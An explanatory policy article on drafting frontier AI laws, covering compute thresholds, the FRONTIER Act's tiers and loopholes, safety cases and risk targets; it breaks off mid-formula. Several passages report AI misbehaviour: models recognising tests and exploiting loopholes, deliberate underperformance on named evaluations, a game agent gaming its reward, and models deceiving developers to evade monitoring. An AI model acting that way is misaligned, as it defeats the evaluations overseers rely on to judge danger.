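# Why lawmakers find frontier AI hard to legislate on

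## What must a law on frontier AI spell out, and what do safety researchers offer?

Frontier AI legislation, much of it still in draft, covers how companies develop and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These models can write software, answer expert-level science questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Only a handful of firms have the money and computing power to build one. The laws aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. AI safety researchers have proposed measures against these harms, including testing, security and shutdown procedures, but few of them have become law unchanged.

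As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, although lawmakers have introduced many AI bills. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, on matters from deepfakes to rogue systems, and almost 150 that they enacted. Members of Congress had introduced dozens more in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

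Frontier AI is hard to legislate on partly because its capabilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which a legislature that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Writing the law is a separate problem from knowing whether a model is dangerous. A legislator who has made up her mind about the risk still has to write clauses that a court can apply to a particular company on a particular day.

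### Five things a statute has to settle

Members of the US House of Representatives who want a law can take the idea to staff lawyers, who turn it into a bill. Those lawyers' own guide, the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), lists what they need to know first: to whom the policy applies, who will carry it out, what happens if someone does not follow it, when it takes effect and which existing laws it touches. The list has no separate question about updating, which a law on AI can hardly do without. Recast for a regulatory statute on frontier AI, the questions come to five:

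1. Whom does the law cover? The text has to pick out companies and models, and leave the others alone.
2. What must they do? The duty has to be definite enough that someone can tell afterwards whether the company performed it.
3. Who checks, and how? It could be the company itself, an auditor that it hires, or a government body with access to the model.
4. What follows a breach? The usual choices are a fine, a court order, a ban on release or damages to the people harmed.
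5. Who may change the details? Either the legislature passes another statute, or it grants the power to some other body, which lawyers call delegation.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the House, addresses each point that a law on frontier AI must spell out. It sorts developers by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), revenue and spending, and requires the larger ones to write and follow a risk plan. It also provides for outside audits, sets civil penalties, and leaves much of the detail to an Under Secretary of Commerce.

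An omission in one part of a law can make the rest ineffective. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns in *Understanding Federal Legislation* that prohibiting conduct may not curtail it if the law has no enforcement mechanism. Small differences in wording also matter. The House's lawyers write "A driver may not run a red light" rather than "Drivers may not run red lights", because a defendant could argue that nobody has broken the plural version until several drivers run several lights. They also concede that some policies do not belong in a statute, either because nobody can state them specifically enough or because the enforcement problems are insurmountable. Some of the safety measures that researchers propose for frontier AI may be among them.

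### Rules and standards

A legislator who knows what she wants people to do can still write it in two ways. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains the difference with speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule: the speed alone decides whether a driver has broken the law. A requirement to travel "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard: a judge or jury has to look into the driving conditions and apply the principle of reasonableness to them. (Engineers use "standard" for a published technical specification, which a lawyer would often class as a set of rules.)

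Until the Montana Supreme Court decided *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* in 1998, Montana's speed law was a standard. It told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. In March 1996 a patrolman followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles and ticketed him for driving at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry, it was daylight, and there was almost no other traffic. Two juries convicted him. On appeal, the judges asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful at that spot. He said he could not give a number, because it would depend on the conditions and on the judgment of the officer, one of about 190 on the state's roads.

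The court struck down the speed provision because drivers could not know when they were breaking it, the text did not specify how to weigh the factors it listed, and it left a basic policy choice to "policemen, judges, and juries". Montana returned to numerical limits, with a maximum of 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, as Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

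Standards can still be lawful. The judges were applying a test for penal statutes, and they left alone Montana's offences of reckless and careless driving. They objected to punishing a driver for speed alone without telling him the speed limit. A law that penalises an AI developer for poor precautions, before anyone has come to harm, is closer to a speeding ticket than to a charge of reckless driving. US courts tolerate looser wording where the penalty is civil, but the developer would have much the same complaint as Stanko, that the law did not say what it required.

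According to the judgment, highway engineers normally calculate sight distances and stopping distances before posting a sign. There is no agreed calculation for setting a comparable limit on frontier AI. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks for AI "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

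According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a rule usually costs more to write, while a standard costs more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Korobkin adds that rules work better where the same dispute recurs often, since the work of matching facts to consequences happens only once. Standards work better where disputes are rare, the facts vary a great deal, or the right answer changes over time. He gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers for leaving it out is wrong within a year, whereas a duty to install whatever precautions are worth their cost stays right.

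On those criteria, frontier AI looks like a case for standards, because there are few developers, and so will be few disputes, and the technology changes month by month. A rule that fixes a number, such as 10^26 operations of training compute, can go out of date before the legislature amends it. But the size of the possible harm favours rules. Courts supply much of a standard's content by ruling on what people have already done, and a ruling on a mass-casualty event comes too late for its victims. Precedent can make a standard more like a rule. Once courts treat any flat without heating as uninhabitable, for example, landlords know for certain that a flat without heating fails the standard. Precedent would build up slowly for frontier AI because there are so few developers to sue.

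### What safety researchers offer

Many of the proposals from researchers start with a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might ask the model to troubleshoot the steps of growing a pathogen, or have it try to break into a practice computer network, and then judge how much it adds to what a person could do without it. Often the result is not a clear pass or fail. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out from their tests that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

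A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training the model to refuse requests for weapons advice or adding a filter that blocks them. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's filters. Incident response is the plan for when something goes wrong anyway. It covers who notices, who can cut off access, whom the company tells and how soon. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring.

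Companies put most of this in a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The FRONTIER Act defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Even a thin plan meets the definition of a framework, so any requirement for rigour has to come from other clauses.

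A framework sets out what a company plans to do. A safety case is more demanding, because the company has to persuade a reader that what it did was enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The practice goes back to the nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and high-rise blocks have since adopted it. Engineers start the document when they start work on the system and maintain it until they decommission the system. The method suits general-purpose models poorly, because they have no single application or operating environment. A safety case has force in law only if somebody competent reads it and has the power to reject it.

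### One proposal, put to the five questions

A typical proposal is that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release. This is clear enough as advice to a company, but as a clause in a statute it would specify little beyond the required action and its deadline.

A requirement to test "models" covers a student's project as well as a leading company's largest system. If one firm trains a model and another retrains it for work in chemistry, the requirement does not make clear which of them must test it.

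The proposal's duty to test is incomplete. Much dangerous knowledge is also ordinary knowledge, and a model that explains how a virus spreads is useful to medical students. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts a model's help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which at least gives a court something to compare. The proposal doesn't draw that line, or specify which test to run, how hard testers must try to draw out the capability, or what counts as a bad result. Even "release" needs a definition, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it. The largest gap is that developers must test but don't have to act on the result, so one that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has still complied.

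The proposal has no provision for checking. If the developer designs, runs and grades the test, a regulator sees only the developer's report of it. Bengio, who also helped to draft the European Union's code for AI models, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Legislators have wavered on whether to require outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, shows that drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included the requirement but the final texts did not, while Illinois's SB 315 kept it. Outside evaluators would still have to deal with models that can detect when they are being tested.

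The proposal sets no fine for a company that does not test or tests carelessly, and it does not say who could stop the release. PauseAI UK's *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a campaign group's briefing for British politicians, finds that the laws of the EU, California and New York also do not require a body with the power to halt a release to evaluate the model first.

Tests also become outdated. A question set that separated safe models from dangerous ones last year may no longer do so, because every model now passes it or models have learned to recognise it. A legislature that writes a particular test into a statute has to pass another statute to replace the test. The PauseAI briefing criticises the thresholds in the US state laws for the same reason, and finds the EU's act more flexible. If the statute names no test, then an agency, a standards body or the developer itself decides in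 practice what the law requires.

A legislature can fill some of these gaps by a vote, such as which companies to cover, how large the fine is and who may amend the details. It can't settle that way which test reveals a dangerous capability, or what score is too high, because researchers don't yet agree themselves. Lawmakers faced a similar problem with bias in automated decisions. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. The field has no agreed number to put in a rule, and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead set a standard, requiring developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. The state then delayed the law's start until at least June 2026.

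### Laws and bills up to December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, sets broadly worded duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells them out. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December; later amendments aligned its coverage with SB 53's. Illinois's SB 315 was "recently approved" when CSIS compared the state texts in mid-2026. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption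 of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would give AI firms a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these federal texts had become law by early December, and H.R. 9925 lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

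## How can a law say which AI systems it covers?

Legislators want frontier AI laws to cover the models that could help cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows which models those are until someone has built and tested them, and sometimes not even then. Drafters therefore use a proxy, a measurable feature that tends to accompany the danger. Most laws and bills so far use training compute, and the usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations.

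A speed limit is a proxy too, since some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, borrows the term "misspecification" from AI research to describe a proxy that stops serving its purpose. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win races. Instead, it drove in tight circles collecting bonuses and never finished. A legal rule can similarly cover too much or too little. If a town bans vehicles from a park to spare visitors diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive because it also keeps out electric cars. If the aim is to stop loud music, the same ban is under-inclusive because people can still carry speakers in by hand.

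The article's closest precedent for AI is a US export control. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed it, so the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, to 85,000. These increases accounted for faster machines, but by then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers without any single machine exceeding the limit. The limit therefore hardly mattered, though the government kept the measure until 2006.

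### Counting operations

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The chips perform about two, a multiplication and an addition, to compute the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model sends each token through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters in that part.

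For a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a legal threshold of 10^26. If the developer adds 12% more data, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10^26 and the law applies, even though the model is hardly more dangerous.

The main advantage of using training compute as the measure is that a company can calculate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state by a group of experts, adds that the data centre's operator may be able to verify the figure from outside. Using large amounts of compute also costs millions of dollars, so a threshold does not cover universities and small firms, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

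The figure of 10^26 has less evidence behind it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced it, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, nothing in the research literature suggested that models above the line were especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of California's SB 1047, which used the same figure, mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all use the same figure. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of AI definitions for lawmakers, found that drafters often reuse legal definitions wholesale, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them.

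Drafters also have to say which operations count. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work counts twice. Developers also run experiments that never lead to a product. In 2024 these took up most of OpenAI's computing capacity, more than final training runs or serving customers, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that some companies may not track the exact compute used for a model.

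SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other substantial changes. But a difference in their wording could matter a good deal to companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses a thousandth of that to adapt it for chemistry. Under SB 53, in the text that CounselStack reproduces, a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which seems to leave the start-up out. The FRONTIER Act has no such phrase. It covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and it includes the original run in the total, so a court could find that the start-up is a frontier developer. The final version of SB 1047 dealt with this case by giving fine-tuning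 its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

### Three ways round the count

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company uses the 10^12-parameter model above to write 10^13 tokens of worked answers, then trains a model with 5 × 10^10 parameters on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Writing the answers takes roughly another 2 × 10^25, because producing text needs only two of the six operations per parameter. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open whether that work counts toward the small model's total, but even if it does, the total stays below a quarter of the threshold. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that it can still inherit much of the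 large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. The formula 6ND leaves out the compute this takes, since the model has to write many attempts before it learns from any of them. The US definitions do count it, which can put a model near the threshold over it. In mid-2025 industry observers estimated that all training after the initial run made up 10 to 20% of the total. At 15%, the example model's 9 × 10^25 operations become 1.06 × 10^26, which puts its developer over the threshold. The definitions count every operation equally, though one spent on practice may add more capability than one spent on reading text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many in the industry expect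 such methods to drive progress with much less compute than the older approach needed.

The count of training computation leaves out inference, the computation a model does when it is used. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem at length before answering, and did better the longer it worked. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites estimates that using ten times more compute on a task often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times more in initial training. On those figures, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and given ten times the usual compute per task would perform roughly like one trained with 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. A company can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one job, much as computer buyers in the 1990s linked machines into clusters. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity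 for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

A legislature could also try to count inference compute, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends. But the user often decides how long a model works on a problem, so a developer could not know before release whether the law applied. Leaving inference out also carries a risk, because new technology can fall outside a narrow definition. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 for digital tape recorders, and its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A court then held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, fell outside the Act. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the law was obsolete in under six years.

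### How well does compute track capability now?

Models trained with more compute still tend to be more capable. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found this pattern on two benchmarks, but also found that newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1, outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute. He had to leave out many of the best models, including o1, because no estimates of their training compute existed. Outsiders therefore could not have checked whether those models exceeded a compute threshold set by law.

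Since o1, capability has risen faster than the older pattern would suggest. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others. It can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and inference, because developers increased both at about the same time. One of its four measures also showed no acceleration. In their comments on the California report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) fairly point out in compute's defence that if two models get the same amount of inference, the one with more training compute usually does better.

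Compute is therefore a reasonable way to pick out this year's largest models, but it doesn't reliably identify the same level of danger from one year to the next. The number of models above the threshold is also growing. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Revenue, spending, capability tests and designation

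Revenue is the easiest alternative to audit, and it shows which firms can afford lawyers and auditors. According to JD Supra, SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, including that of affiliates. But revenue has little to do with danger, because a lab that gives its model away or isn't selling anything yet earns little however capable the model is.

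A spending threshold can cover a lab before its first product, because spending comes before revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in this one. It would miss a firm that gets close to the frontier for less than that, for instance by distillation. Spending can also be hard to measure. The FRONTIER Act counts spending "attributable to" AI development, so a company that uses one data centre both to train models and to serve customers has to decide how much of the bill to count.

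A capability test comes closest to what legislators care about. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, does not use compute as a criterion. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the act would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security or public safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the evaluations.

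If a law covers models based on their capabilities, a company has to test its model to find out whether the law applies, and before training it can only guess. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this kind of trigger rewards developers for not looking for dangerous capabilities, because undiscovered ones bring no duties. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht expects such triggers to fail in one of two ways. If an expert panel decides, companies can't predict the outcome, and if the statute names exact tests, a developer can have its model underperform on them. Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" makes guessing harder because it covers capabilities the model doesn't yet have.

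Under official designation, a government body decides which models are covered. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials can change such tests quickly, and developers can't train a model to pass tests they have never seen, but they can't plan for them either. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the order does not explain how the NSA will draw the line, and that developers may never learn the results. Montana's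 Attorney General could not tell Stanko what speed was lawful, and an AI developer would similarly be unable to find out whether its model was covered. The order does less harm than the speed law because companies cooperate voluntarily and face no penalty under it, but a statute with fines would need a published test. The order also considers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities.

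Most drafters combine several measures, and whether a model must meet all of them or just one matters as much as the numbers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses SB 1047 as an example. The early version covered any model that met either its compute test or its capability test, which guarded against missing dangerous models that were trained cheaply. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the capability test with a training cost of more than $100 million and required a model to meet both the compute and cost tests, so that the bill wouldn't cover cheap models once the price of compute had fallen.

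### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and a lab with no customers

The FRONTIER Act also joins its conditions with "and". Each tier adds to the duties of the one before it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each newly released model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
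| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in the past 36 months | Retain an independent verification organisation to assess whether its risk reduction is adequate |

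In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin of Florida described the target as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not start-ups.

A lab that has spent $6 billion over three years and trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations stays in the lowest tier if it has earned only $20 million from a few research contracts. Its spending is six times the minimum for a large frontier developer, but its revenue is below $50 million. It needs no framework, audit or registration. When it releases a model, it has to publish a report that includes any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its framework, but that part can be empty because the lab doesn't need a framework.

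If the lab doesn't release the model, it doesn't even have to file the report. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a lab that uses its model only for its own research never deploys it. The lab would still have to report a theft of the weights or a loss of control. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the lab's work under the bill's emergency power, but only large developers have to file the regular reports on internal use that might reveal a reason to do so.

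Suppose the lab then puts a product on sale and takes in $50 million in a few weeks. The bill recalculates revenue and spending on the first day of each month, and gives a developer that newly qualifies as large at least 90 days to publish its framework. The public could use the lab's first major model for months before the framework existed.

The revenue condition does very little for start-ups in the usual sense, because the spending condition already excludes every firm that has spent less than $1 billion. It removes only developers that have spent at least that much and sold almost nothing. Similarly, at the higher thresholds, a company that spends $40 billion and earns $4 billion avoids independent verification. A drafter could close the gap by deleting the revenue condition or changing "and" to "or", but "or" would also cover a firm with $50 million in revenue and modest AI spending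 if it had trained one model above the threshold.

The bill adds affiliates' revenue to the lab's, so if a large corporation owns the lab, the corporation's revenue is supposed to count too. But the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns the lab directly. The intention is clear enough that a court might include direct owners anyway, but a drafter could fix the wording before a court has to interpret it.

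### Moving the line

Whether legislators should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as all models grow, or it will eventually cover too many. One meant to cover every model above a given level of danger has to fall, because better training methods produce the same capability with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold would eventually miss some of those models.

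The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, currently 10^25 operations, by delegated act (a measure adopted under powers the Act grants) in response to better algorithms or hardware. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage than it would if coverage depended on the number alone.

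California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, but Maldonado notes that it requires nothing further, so any change is left to the legislature. Arnold and Bernardo think updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, and they expect a law that isn't updated to stop covering what lawmakers intended.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the most the Under Secretary can do in response is leave it unchanged. The Under Secretary also can't extend the law to the lab with no customers, because that would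 require lowering the $50 million threshold.

Businesses fear that an agency will use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. Legislators can rule that out by letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a less rigid safeguard, a clause that lets the agency move the threshold in either direction, but only to cover the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named risk.

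Lowering the threshold also has limited value. Epoch AI finds that open models that run on a personal computer usually match frontier capabilities in less than a year. A threshold low enough to cover such models once they have a dangerous capability would apply to a great many developers and hobbyists, most of them harmless and many of them abroad.

How quickly a threshold can be changed matters as well as the direction. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia modified its products to fall just outside the limits. A year later the department issued a new rule that covered the modified chips and took effect in less than a week. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would first go through public comment and then wait at least 180 days. Since thresholds can only be raised, which relieves companies of duties, the delay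 hurts companies more than the public. The delay would be a serious weakness if Congress also allowed thresholds to be lowered.

### Models, companies or uses

Most defenders of compute thresholds make modest claims for them. Pistillo and colleagues want the threshold to be a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using compute alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts it as a pre-screen but not as a way to govern a model once people are using it. How accurate the filter has to be depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. If developers only have to file a report and run some tests, wrongly including a harmless model means a few weeks of paperwork. If they need a licence or an expensive audit, that mistake is hard to justify, and companies have more reason to stay just below the threshold.

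Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies instead. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper. The two point to dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A capable agent with no knowledge of biology could be dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has that knowledge. A law that requires disclosures for each new model also has to define when an altered model counts as new. If the law covers companies, they can instead report at regular intervals on what they find in any of their systems.

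Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look past such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that the few firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by contrast, calls generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable at present. Arnold and Bernardo agree, arguing that the special problems come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably.

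The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. It covers a developer only if one of the developer's models was trained with enough computation, but the developer's size then determines most of its duties, several of which concern the whole company, such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. The weakness is that a company that spent $5 billion on many small models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, would not be covered at all.

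*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) favors regulating what people do with AI over regulating the model. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and a rule for the model has to ignore nearly everything that makes one use riskier than another. A rule tied to a technique also encourages people to switch techniques. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops apply to plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

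They make an exception, allowing a law to use a technical proxy where a rule about uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their examples of harms that may call for action in advance include AI-assisted bioweapons and loss of control over advanced systems, the main concerns of frontier AI laws. Rules about use would have particular trouble addressing loss of control. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a hospital or bank that later buys access to it has little chance of noticing, and the developer may already have been relying on the model for months.

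## Can a law say how safe is safe enough?

Once a law has defined which developers it covers, it has to set how much risk they may take. This is the hardest part of a frontier AI statute to write, because AI risk has no agreed unit and no accepted test has a pass mark that means "safe". Most drafters have instead used words such as "reasonable" and "acceptable", which leaves someone else to decide how much risk those words allow.

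### Where aviation got its number

Some dangerous industries have a numerical limit on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that could bring it down, and divided the allowance equally among them:

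10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight-hour

The accident rate came from counting real accidents, though the hundred was a guess and "no worse than before" was a value judgment. Manufacturers can also show that they meet the target by measuring how often components fail and combining the results, so they don't have to fly for a billion hours, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years. If a hydraulic system and its fully independent backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

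Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, because reactor disasters are too rare to give a reliable rate. Engineers instead estimate the risk from the failures of pumps, valves and other parts, which happen often enough to count. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, even this industry, with its decades of data, uses an open-ended standard: operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

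Nobody can yet break a frontier model down into components with known failure rates. Its safeguards are not fully independent either, since a prompt that gets past the model's training to refuse may also get past the filter. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, unlike for nuclear power, society has never agreed on an acceptable level of risk for AI, and that AI companies can therefore use safety engineering terms to make claims that nobody can verify.

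### The missing unit

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, applying certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is a proxy for risk, because it leaves out how likely the harm is and often who might want to cause it.

The wording also differs from company to company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three leading developers had written about hacking. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no hacking threshold, because the company had dropped the category without ever settling what the threshold should be. One model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay under Google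 DeepMind's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a research workshop, identifies a similar problem with "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for a model's help with biological weapons. The phrase names the right worry but gives no quantity that an enforcer could apply consistently.

Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit. For each kind of attack they calculate:

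expected harm per year = N × P × h

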